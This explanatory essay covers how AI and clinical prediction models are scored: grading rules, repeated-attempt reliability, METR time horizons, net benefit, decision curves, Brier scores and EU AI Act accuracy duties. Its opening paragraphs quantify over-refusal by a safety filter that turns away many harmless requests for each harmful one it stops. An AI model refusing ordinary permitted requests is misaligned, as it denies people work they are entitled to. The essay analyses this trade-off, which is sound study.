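Safety filters are designed to refuse harmful requests, but they can also refuse harmless ones or let harmful ones through. Anthropic published figures for both in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In an automated test, a filter aimed mainly at weapons of mass destruction cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

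An increase of 0.38 points matters because harmful requests of this kind are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, the filter would stop about 82 more harmful ones and refuse about 3,800 more harmless ones, or roughly 47 for each additional harmful request it stops. The real ratio could be quite different, because the test requests were unusually hard to refuse and the share of harmful requests is hypothetical. A ratio of 47 is easy to defend if the filter stops requests for help with a nerve agent, but much harder to defend if it stops swearing.

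### How the grader reads an answer

Answers are not always easy to classify as right, wrong or missing. A program or another language model has to do this, and the rules it follows can change a model's score by more than the difference between two models' scores.

Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, examined multiple-choice benchmarks for models that read both images and text. The grading program looks for an option letter in the reply. If it can't find one, it applies a fallback rule, and the eight benchmarks they studied don't agree on what that rule should be:

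| Fallback when the reply has no readable option | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Choose the option whose spelling is closest to the reply | MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA |
| Use a language model to extract the answer, then choose the closest option | MathVista |
| Choose an option at random | MMMU, ScienceQA |
| Count the reply as "yes" | POPE |
| Mark the reply wrong | MathVision |

The MMAD benchmark tests models on industrial inspection. For one question, a model had to say whether a part was defective, but it replied only that the object was a nail. The scoring program rated this reply closer in spelling to "Yes" than to "No" and marked it correct.

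Hasan and Lwowski rescored five models' stored replies to MMAD's 1,670 questions, changing only the fallback rule for replies without a clear letter. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% with the closest-spelling rule and 44.4% when such replies counted as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2%, respectively. The other three models always gave a clear letter, so their scores did not change.

To check the rules, people read 110 of the unreadable replies without knowing the right answers. Only 23% of these replies gave a definite choice, but the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. Marking them all wrong was also unfair, because 17% stated the right answer in words. On this sample, marking them all wrong gives a much better estimate of the number of correct answers, though Hasan and Lwowski found that the least bad rule depends on the model. They recommend that benchmarks report the number of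 unreadable replies and scores under at least two rules.

Even when the letters in a response are clear, the intended answer can be ambiguous, because a reasoning model may mention several options while working through a problem. One such model's score on MMAD changed by 9.5 points depending on whether the scoring program took the first letter or the last.

Open-ended questions give the grader more discretion. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) built a benchmark of 406 questions on Indian financial regulation and graded the same replies from 12 models in two ways. One method, strict text matching, gave no credit for "19,000 crore" if the reference answer was "Rs. 19,000 crore" (a crore is ten million). The other used a language model as judge. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.27, which is not significantly different from zero.

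DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under strict matching, with 75.1%. The judge accepted 94% of the answers that strict matching rejected, and when Pall counted an answer as correct if it passed either test, the model tied for first place. Pall doesn't propose this as the correct rule, because it can only raise scores, and it raises them most for models with the most answers that only the judge accepted.

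Some of the disagreement between the rankings may be due to chance. The judge gave all 12 models between 87% and 95%, and with 406 questions a score of 92% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The models also had different limits on reply length. But the gap for DeepSeek is far too large to be due to chance. Neither method is right for every purpose. A bank that feeds answers into other software needs them in the expected format, while an analyst who reads the answers needs only the correct number. The acceptable rounding error also depends on the purpose. A grader that allows an error of 1% would accept 18,900 crore in place of 19,000, which is fine for a rough estimate but not for a legal limit on dividends.

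### Once, or every time

Most benchmark scores describe a single attempt at each question. Someone who runs a model thousands of times a day also needs to know how often it succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same question. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability q on one attempt succeeds on all k attempts with probability qᵏ, and at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

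| Success on one attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.2% |

A developer could truthfully describe the model in the second row as over 99.9%, 90% or 43% successful. The 99.9% figure is relevant if somebody can easily recognise a good result among eight, for example by running tests on a computer program. The 43% figure is relevant if every failure reaches a customer. A model needs a success rate of about 98.7% on each attempt to have a 90% chance of completing eight without a failure.

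In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across a family, the same models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest.

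For the top models, the drop is roughly what independent errors would produce: at a success rate of 96% to 98%, four independent attempts would all succeed 85% to 92% of the time. The stricter score therefore mainly makes these models' small error rates visible, rather than revealing a separate weakness. It is more informative across the whole field. Among 12 representative models, the share of families with at least one success in four ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the share with consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

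Independence is often a poor assumption, however. The research organisation METR tests AI agents on software tasks, running each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate would be 50%, and it would succeed in all eight runs of a task for about a third of the tasks, rather than the 0.4% that independence implies. A user who learns which tasks are in the reliable third can rely on the agent for those. For eight different tasks picked at random, the chance of completing them all is still 0.4%.

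### How long a task, at what success rate

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, has a required success rate built into it. It is the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to task length, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Using 80% instead gives a shorter horizon.

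METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025 and found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a forum comment on METR's report (tdo, 2025). The required success rate can also affect which model looks better. Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than o3, at 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes, but it had no lead over o3 at 80%, where o3 and Claude Opus 4 had shared the previous record of 20 minutes.

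Many users need a success rate far above 80%. If the curve has the standard logistic shape, with task length on a logarithmic scale, the two figures for GPT-5 imply a horizon of about 9 minutes at 90% success and half a minute at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore an illustration of how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises, not a measurement.

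By November 2026, public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR has found that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. If the ratio between the two is the same for the newest models as it was for GPT-5, their 80% horizon is about 5 hours, roughly nine months behind their 50% horizon. An employer would be seriously mistaken to read "27 hours" as the amount of work they can hand over without checking, but they may not have to wait long for a model that does the same work more reliably.

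Horizon estimates also depend on the statistical method. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

### Combining several tests

Leaderboards often average a model's scores on different tests. If model A scores 90 on coding and 60 on medicine, and model B scores 75 and 78, model A averages 75 and model B averages 76.5.

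| Weight on coding / medicine | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 75.0 | 76.5 | B |
| 60% / 40% | 78.0 | 76.2 | A |

The lead changes when coding makes up about 54.5% of the average. A software company and a hospital should use different weights, and neither has much reason to adopt the leaderboard's. A model that was better on both tests would lead at any weights, so a buyer should look for one before arguing about the average.

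Equal weighting can also mean giving the same weight to each question or to each type of task. In Pall's benchmark, 174 of the 406 questions ask the model to interpret a rule and 62 ask whether two passages contradict each other. Averaging over questions gives interpretation a weight of 43% and contradictions 15%, while averaging over the four types of task gives each 25%. A question's weight also doesn't show how much it affects the ranking. All 12 models scored the same on 148 of the questions, so those questions don't affect it.

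Some leaderboards rank the models on each test and average the ranks, which avoids averaging scores on different scales. A and B then tie, because each has one first place and one second. Suppose model C is added, scoring 85 on coding and 50 on medicine. C is worse than A on both tests, but it pushes B down to third place in coding. A's average rank is now 1.5 and B's is 2, so A leads. If C had instead scored 70 on both tests, it would have pushed A down to third place in medicine, and B would lead, even though A's and B's own scores are the same in both cases.

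*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the order of the models varied from test to test, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking.

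Disagreement between tests also makes a varied benchmark useful. If every test put the models in the same order, changing the weights wouldn't affect the overall ranking, but a single test would be enough to find it. A buyer can learn more from a leaderboard that covers coding, medicine and law than from one that covers only coding, as long as the broader one publishes separate scores. But the broader leaderboard's overall ranking will depend more on the weights and on which other models are listed.

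## Scores and charts that show the cost of errors

A leaderboard that publishes separate test scores lets each buyer choose how to weight them. Developers of classifiers can offer a similar choice by reporting results at a stated cost ratio, or across a range of ratios, instead of giving one summary score that assumes a ratio without stating it. Most methods for doing this come from medical statistics, where the usual measure is net benefit.

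### Net benefit

Net benefit is the number of real cases a system flags, minus a deduction for false alarms, divided by the number of people assessed. If a missed case is as bad as r false alarms, each false alarm cancels out 1/r of a case found:

net benefit = [(true positives) − (false positives)/r] / (all cases)

Medical papers such as *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* write the weight 1/r as t/(1 − t), where t is the decision threshold. The two are equal because t = 1/(1 + r).

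In the screening example with r = 10, setting A has a net benefit of (160 − 49)/10,000, or 0.0111, and setting B has (100 − 9.8)/10,000, or 0.0090. Flagging nobody gives zero, and flagging everyone gives (200 − 980)/10,000, or −0.078. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that the unit of net benefit is the true positive, so A's result is as good as finding 111 cases per 10,000 people with no false alarms.

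Net benefit ranks the options in the same order as the total cost used earlier, because it equals the prevalence minus a fraction, which is the total cost divided by the product of r and the number of people. Its advantage is that zero is the value for having no system and flagging nobody, so a system with a negative net benefit does more harm than that.

The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 people at several cost ratios.

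| Cost ratio | Setting A | Setting B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −330 | 2 | −9,600 |
| 5 | 62 | 80 | −1,760 |
| 10 | 111 | 90 | −780 |
| 50 | 150 | 98 | 4 |
| 300 | 158 | 100 | 167 |

A overtakes B at a ratio near 6.5, where each is worth 85 cases.

### Drawing and reading a decision curve

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the decision curve in 2006. It shows net benefit at many thresholds, and an analyst draws it as follows:

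1. Choose the range of thresholds that reasonable users might have, before looking at any results.
2. Take one threshold t in that range and flag everyone whose score is at least t.
3. Count the true and false positives and calculate the net benefit, using t/(1 − t) as the weight on false positives.
4. Repeat for other thresholds, and plot net benefit on the vertical axis against t on the horizontal axis.
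5. Add a curve for flagging everyone and a flat line at zero for flagging nobody.

The threshold determines who gets flagged and how much weight false alarms carry. For a test that gives only a yes or no result, changing the threshold changes only the weight.

Models P and Q from earlier give these points:

| Threshold | Cost ratio | Flag everyone | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.092 |
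| 5% | 19 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.079 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| 15% | 5.7 | −0.059 | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.125 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.286 | 0.036 | 0 |

If the doctors in a clinic have thresholds between 2% and 10%, Q is best for all of them, and they can adopt it without agreeing on a single threshold. If their thresholds run from 15% to 30%, P is best. If they run from 5% to 20%, the curves cross inside the range, at about 11%, so the chart doesn't show one best choice for all of them.

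Vickers and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented study of men whose blood test suggests possible prostate cancer, 10% of whom have the high-grade kind. The chart stops at a risk threshold of 20% because they think requiring a higher risk before accepting a biopsy would be unreasonable. Urologists usually offer all these men a biopsy, so a model has to do better than that policy. This one does, except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to sparing about 40 in every 100 men an unnecessary biopsy without missing any high-grade cancer.

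The threshold has to be based on the harms of the two errors, and the curve then shows whether the model helps people who use that threshold. Some researchers instead choose the threshold from the curve. *Survival analysis using machine learning in transplantation*, a 2025 tutorial, says the threshold where the curve peaks can be considered the best one. But a calibrated model's curve is always highest at its left-hand end, because a higher threshold gives each false alarm more weight. P and Q both peak at a threshold of zero, where false alarms have no weight and the ideal policy is to flag everyone.

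A small gap between two curves may not justify the extra work of using the better model. Suppose Q requires an extra blood test, and doctors would give even a perfect test to at most 500 people to find one case. The burden of each test then equals 1/500 of the benefit of finding a case, so Q's net benefit falls by 0.002. At a threshold of 10%, Q's lead over P would shrink from about 0.006 to 0.004.

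### Cost curves

Chris Drummond and Robert Holte's cost curve, also published in 2006, plots cost instead of benefit, so lower is better. The vertical axis shows the total cost as a share of what it would be if the system got every case wrong. The horizontal axis combines the prevalence p and the cost ratio r in one number:

x = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p)]

The chart shows each model setting as a straight line from its false positive rate at x = 0 to its false negative rate at x = 1. Setting A's line runs from 5% to 20% and B's from 1% to 50%. They cross at x = 0.118, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 6.5 at a prevalence of 2% and 66.5 at a prevalence of 0.2%. One chart therefore covers both screening populations, provided the error rates stay the same, whereas each population would need its own decision curve. However, few doctors could find their own position on the horizontal axis without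 a calculator.

A cost curve for a whole model assumes that users always find the best threshold for their costs, because the analyst draws a line for every possible threshold and follows the lowest one. A decision curve instead applies each user's threshold to the scores as they are, so it reveals poor calibration that a cost curve can hide.

### A Brier score for plausible thresholds

A developer comparing dozens of models may want a single number instead of a chart. The Brier score is a common choice, but Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, showed that it can pick the wrong test. In their main example, 20% of cancer patients have a tumour that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes does relatively little harm, but missing the spread lets the cancer return. Surgeons can choose between two tests:

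| | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 50% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 50% |
| Brier score, reading results as 0% or 100% | 0.140 | 0.410 |
| Brier score, reading results as calibrated probabilities | 0.117 | 0.139 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.098 | 0.169 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.096 | 0.146 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.090 | 0.090 |

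The sensitive test raises four extra false alarms for each extra case it finds, so it is better for anyone with a threshold below 20%. That should include most surgeons here, yet the specific test has the better Brier score on either reading.

Assel and colleagues attribute this to the Brier score's dependence on prevalence. When most patients don't have the condition, the score favours a test that classifies those patients correctly. Flores and colleagues attribute the problem to the implausible thresholds that the Brier score includes in its average. In this example, four-fifths of the threshold range lies above 20%, where the specific test is better.

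The problem can arise even for a single patient. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example from earlier work in which a patient has a true risk of 10%. A model that predicts 0% has a better expected Brier score (0.100) than one that predicts 25% (0.1125). But a doctor using a 5% risk threshold would make the wrong decision with the first prediction and the right one with the second.

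Assel and colleagues weren't arguing against every use of the Brier score, and they use it themselves in the early stages of developing a model. Flores and colleagues go further and adapt it for clinical decisions, by averaging only over thresholds between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. If nobody's threshold is above 10%, lowering a score from 55% to 10% changes no decision. Their method therefore moves every score outside the range to the nearest limit, which they call clipping. It then calculates the Brier score and subtracts what perfect predictions would get after the same clipping:

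bounded Brier score = [(Brier score after clipping) − (Brier score of perfect predictions after clipping)] / (b − a)

For thresholds from 5% to 10%, P scores (0.08775 − 0.08325)/0.05, or 0.09, and Q scores (0.08625 − 0.08325)/0.05, or 0.06. So Q is better for these users, although P has the better ordinary Brier score. Flores and colleagues reran the comparisons of Assel and colleagues and found that the bounded score ranked the tests and models much as net benefit did at a 5% threshold.

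*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) also adapts the score to clinical use, but gives thresholds different weights instead of excluding some. Flores and colleagues object that practitioners would find it hard to choose or justify the shape of such weights, whereas decision curves already require them to choose a range of thresholds.

Their case study is about tamoxifen, for which they considered risk thresholds from 1.66% to 3% plausible. They compared four models that predict breast cancer. Two use logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, and two use XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They trained one of the XGBoost models to focus on a threshold of 2%.

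| Model | AUC | Brier score | Bounded Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost adjusted to 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The adjusted model has by far the worst ordinary Brier score, but its bounded score is 18% better than the others'. Moderate changes to the limits didn't alter the ranking. The test favoured the adjusted model, because the researchers had tuned it to a threshold inside the range they scored it on. The bounded score also doesn't measure whether probabilities outside the range are right, so a woman who gets a 20% probability from this model shouldn't take the figure literally.

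Flores and colleagues released a Python package, briertools, that calculates the bounded scores and draws regret and decision curves. It also splits a model's loss into a part due to poor calibration and a part due to poor ranking. In the breast cancer data, the ordinary XGBoost model ranked women slightly worse than logistic regression did, but it had a lower log loss because it was better calibrated.

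### The 2025 guidance for medical models

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for medical prediction models against two criteria. The first is whether the measure is proper, as the Brier score and log loss are. The second is whether it has a clear focus, meaning that it either describes statistical performance alone or properly accounts for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and only F1 met neither.

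Accuracy is not a proper score at most thresholds doctors use, because a model can score higher on average by misreporting risk. Suppose a woman has a 30% risk of cancer and the threshold for flagging patients is 10%. A model that correctly reports 30% flags her, and accuracy counts that as an error 70% of the time. A model that wrongly reports 5% does not flag her, and accuracy counts that as correct 70% of the time.

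| Measure or plot | Assessment |
|---|---|
| AUC | Essential, as a measure of ranking only |
| Calibration plot | Essential |
| Net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of usefulness | Essential |
| Plot of the scores of people with and without the condition | Essential |
| Accuracy, F1 and other measures at one threshold | Improper unless the threshold is 50% or equals the prevalence |
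| Area under the precision-recall curve | Ignores true negatives and has no clear interpretation |
| Partial AUC, which covers only part of the ROC curve | Has no basis in the costs of errors |

AUC is on the essential list despite Hand's criticism, but Van Calster and colleagues recommend it only for judging how well a model separates people with the condition from people without it. They say that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. ADNEX, for example, has an AUC of 0.91, and clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds for it between 5% and 40%, which correspond to cost ratios of 19 and 1.5. The AUC can't show whether the model helps at either end of that range, which requires net benefit.

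### Kidneys and a grid of cost ratios

Some researchers report a grid of results at a few chosen thresholds or cost ratios. A grid can include the error counts that a curve leaves out. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, an October 2026 study, supplements its decision curves with the consequences per 1,000 heart patients at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%.

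*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of cost ratios for kidneys from deceased donors. In the United States, organisations that recover organs offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. Staff can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of sequence, but then they pass over patients with a higher priority.

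The researchers trained models to predict whether one of the first 100 patients on the list would accept a kidney. Leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence carries a penalty of one unit, and needlessly removing an easy-to-place one carries a penalty of r units. A kidney stays in sequence if its predicted probability of early acceptance is at least 1/(1 + r). The researchers used seven values of r from 0.1 to 9, which give thresholds from 91% down to 10%.

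Most of the detailed results are for r = 0.5, which treats a hard-to-place kidney left in sequence as twice as bad as an easy one needlessly taken out. These come from a test on 21,574 kidneys:

| Method | Accuracy | Average cost per kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off on a standard kidney quality score | 74.4% | 0.245 |
| Quality score turned into a calibrated probability | 73.9% | 0.180 |
| Random forest | 80.1% | 0.140 |
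| XGBoost | 81.5% | 0.131 |

The fixed cut-off is slightly more accurate than the calibrated score, but its average cost is 36% higher. The published figures imply that, per 1,000 kidneys, the cut-off leaves about 234 hard-to-place kidneys in sequence and needlessly takes out 22, while the calibrated score leaves about 99 and needlessly takes out 162. Someone who cares more about protecting the order of the list could reasonably prefer the cut-off's errors, so results at other ratios are worth publishing. Pollack and colleagues leave it to future work to find out what ratio transplant staff would choose.

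They also built a system that passes uncertain decisions about kidneys to a person. It combines two sets of simple rules, each of which gives a 99% confidence interval for the probability of early acceptance. A set of rules recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. The system defers if neither set recommends an action or if the two recommend different actions. At r = 0.5 it deferred 6.5% of kidneys, and deferral was most common when r was near 1. In the test, XGBoost made the deferred decisions instead of an expert, and the average cost did not include an expert's time.

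### Putting a price on handing over a case

Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, propose a score that does take handovers into account. A correct automatic decision earns one point, a wrong one loses k points, and a case that goes to a person earns zero. The average per case is

value = (share handled automatically) × [(share of those right) − k × (share of those wrong)]

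An organisation that sent every case to a person would get a value of zero, so a model with a negative value is worse than no model. If the model's confidence is calibrated, it should handle a case only when its probability of being right is above k/(k + 1). The same rule applies to a language model deciding whether to answer.

Suppose one system answers every customer request and gets 90% right, while another answers 80% of requests, gets 95% of those right and passes on the rest. A correct answer scores 1, an error scores −k and a request passed on scores 0. At k = 1, the first system averages 0.80 per request and the second 0.72. At k = 4, the first averages 0.50 and the second 0.60. The more cautious system is better when an error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

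Sayin and colleagues point out that judging models by accuracy amounts to setting k to zero, which treats a wrong automatic decision as no worse than asking a person. This is compatible with the earlier result that accuracy sets r to 1, because r compares the two kinds of error with each other, while k compares an error with handing the decision to a person.

They tested the score on several text classification tasks. In one, models judged whether Amazon reviews of electronics were favourable, after training on reviews of other products. The table compares a top model from a public leaderboard with plain logistic regression. Recalibration here means adjusting a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right.

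| | Accuracy | Value at k = 4 | Value at k = 8 | Value at k = 8, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard model | 80.8% | 0.148 | −0.354 | 0.112 |
| Logistic regression | 76.2% | 0.162 | 0.053 | 0.119 |

At k = 8, a company would lose by using the more accurate model as supplied, because the model is often confident when it is wrong. Recalibration removes nearly all of the gap between the two models.

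The score gives every handover the same value, which is a strong assumption. As in the clinic with limited places, the staff who take over cases can run out of time, and then an extra handover delays all the others. An organisation in that position would need a penalty for handovers that grows with the queue.

### Unknown, unequal and incomparable costs

All of these methods need a cost ratio or a range of ratios, and often nobody knows what it should be. Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can act on a prediction without some threshold. If a man's predicted risk is 40% and no one can say whether that is high, the prediction is useless to him. Medical evidence can narrow the range. If a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of users, it is worth taking only for people whose risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the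 drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

The harm an error does also differs between people. If one model is best across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, this doesn't affect the choice of model, and each patient can apply their own threshold to its predictions. If the curves cross within that range, Vickers and colleagues suggest a fuller analysis that measures patients' preferences.

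Net benefit averages over patients and gives every case found the same value. But men who agree about the importance of surviving prostate cancer may disagree about how much the side effects of treatment reduce the value of finding it. Flores and colleagues designed their bounded score to allow for such differences, although it still assumes that a missed case harms everyone equally.

A range is less helpful when false alarms harm one group and missed cases harm another, as in police face searches. The two groups may want very different thresholds. A chart can show the effects of each threshold, but not which group's view should prevail.

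Staff who decide when to depart from the kidney list already trade unfairness to patients near the top against wasted kidneys, whether or not they write down a ratio. Some people will still reject a common scale, perhaps because they think no number of wasted kidneys can be equivalent to that unfairness. The staff's decisions don't prove that the two harms are comparable, which is another reason to publish the separate error counts next to any net benefit or average cost.

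### Calibration and false precision

A decision curve applies thresholds directly to a model's probabilities, so poor calibration affects the curve. Assel and colleagues compared four versions of one model, all with an AUC of 0.75, in a population where 20% of people have the condition.

| | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Overestimates risk | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
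| Underestimates risk | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Severely underestimates risk | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| No model, treat everyone | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |

At thresholds of 5% and 10%, both versions that underestimate risk are worse than treating everyone. The difference is visible in net benefit but not in AUC, which is the same for all four versions. Real models have had the same problem. *Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two models for prostate biopsy in which the one with the higher AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, was somewhat miscalibrated. Vickers and colleagues cite the same comparison as finding that a model had a lower net benefit than giving every man a biopsy, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

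A decision curve drawn from one hospital's patients can mislead another hospital, because the model may not be well calibrated for the second hospital's patients. The second hospital should check the model on its own patients and recalibrate it if necessary. If the model's scores are not probabilities, as with Epic's sepsis model, the hospital can still calculate net benefit for a particular alert setting, because the formula needs only the error counts and the harm of a false alarm relative to a missed case.

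Even with good calibration, a figure such as 0.0111 can look more authoritative than it is, because it depends on someone's choice of r = 10 and on a limited number of cases. In the screening example, only 60 real cases separate A from B, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio at which A overtakes B runs from about 5 to 8.6.

Vickers and colleagues think confidence intervals matter little when choosing between options. They say a person in a hurry should take a bus that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. This is good advice when switching is free, but a hospital that has to pay for a new system has reason to ask how certain the improvement is.

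For the screening programme, a developer could report that A is better at ratios above about 9 and B at ratios below about 5, and that the test doesn't show which is better in between. A clinic with a ratio of 7 would lose little by choosing either, since A's net benefit there is 90 cases per 10,000 people and B's is 86.

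## What documentation and law require to be disclosed

A clinic can compare settings A and B by its own weighting of the two types of error only if it has the error counts for each setting. The developer usually has these counts, but which of them the clinic sees depends on the law, professional guidelines and what the developer chooses to publish.

### The accuracy duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses such as education, law enforcement and public services, and AI in products that need an outside safety check before sale, such as MRI scanners. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act gives no figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the European Commission has explained accuracy here as the system's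 ability to do the task it was designed for, not the share of right answers.

The provider, the company that develops and sells the system, must write two documents. The instructions for use (Article 13) are for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. They must state the accuracy the deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups. The technical documentation (Annex IV) is for regulators and certification bodies. It must explain why the chosen metrics suit the system and give its accuracy both overall and for the groups the deployer will use it on.

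A buyer learns which metric the provider chose, but only the authorities are entitled to know why. In most cases providers assess their own compliance, so the reasons may go unread outside the company unless an authority asks for the file.

Neither Article 13 nor Annex IV mentions decision thresholds or the two error rates by name. An authority could argue that a threshold is one of the "main classification choices" Annex IV requires the provider to describe, but that wouldn't help the deployer.

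Accuracy alone doesn't show how many cases a system misses. Suppose the developer of the screening model declares an accuracy of 94.7% for setting A, and a clinic knows that 2% of its 10,000 patients have the condition, as in the developer's test. The clinic can expect 530 errors, but these could range from 530 false alarms and no missed cases to 330 false alarms and all 200 cases missed. If the developer also disclosed the true positive rate of 80%, the clinic could calculate that it should expect 40 missed cases and 490 false alarms.

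### Later dates and a standard without a draft

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for products, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation left the wording of Articles 13 and 15 alone. Several of its other provisions affect what people will be able to find out:

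- If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. (The Act as adopted in 2024 gave systems meant for public authorities until August 2030.)
- The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. It has to specify those cases by August 2027.
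- Small and medium-sized companies can fill in a simplified form instead of writing full technical documentation.
- Providers and deployers may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This removes one excuse for not having subgroup figures, although the new permission doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias.

Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally adopted for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. In February 2026 the working group for the draft standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", was about to send it to the Commission, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

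The standards bodies have since split the project. Luxembourg's official list for July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), gives "Transparency" as the title of Part 2, prEN 18229-2. Accuracy has become Part 4, prEN 18229-4, and robustness Part 5. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, dates the start of both projects to 4 August 2026 and lists no draft for Part 4. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, although the summary is about transparency, with a draft edition due in January 2027.

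That leaves about 16 months between the start of the accuracy project and the first date on which the duty applies. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write the standards, have made that schedule easier to meet by deciding to skip the final vote on a draft that does well in public consultation. They will deal with any comments in the next version. A draft that fails consultation can also recover quickly. The one on quality management failed in January 2026, drawing 1,288 comments, and was on Luxembourg's list of published standards by July.

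Outsiders have trouble following how EU standards for AI are developed because drafts are confidential. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned scope of Part 4 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, not specific to any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the finished standard to cover how to select and document metrics but not what error rates are acceptable, because European standards bodies usually avoid difficult value judgements. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that the Act's robustness duty gives providers little concrete direction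 on how to show that they comply.

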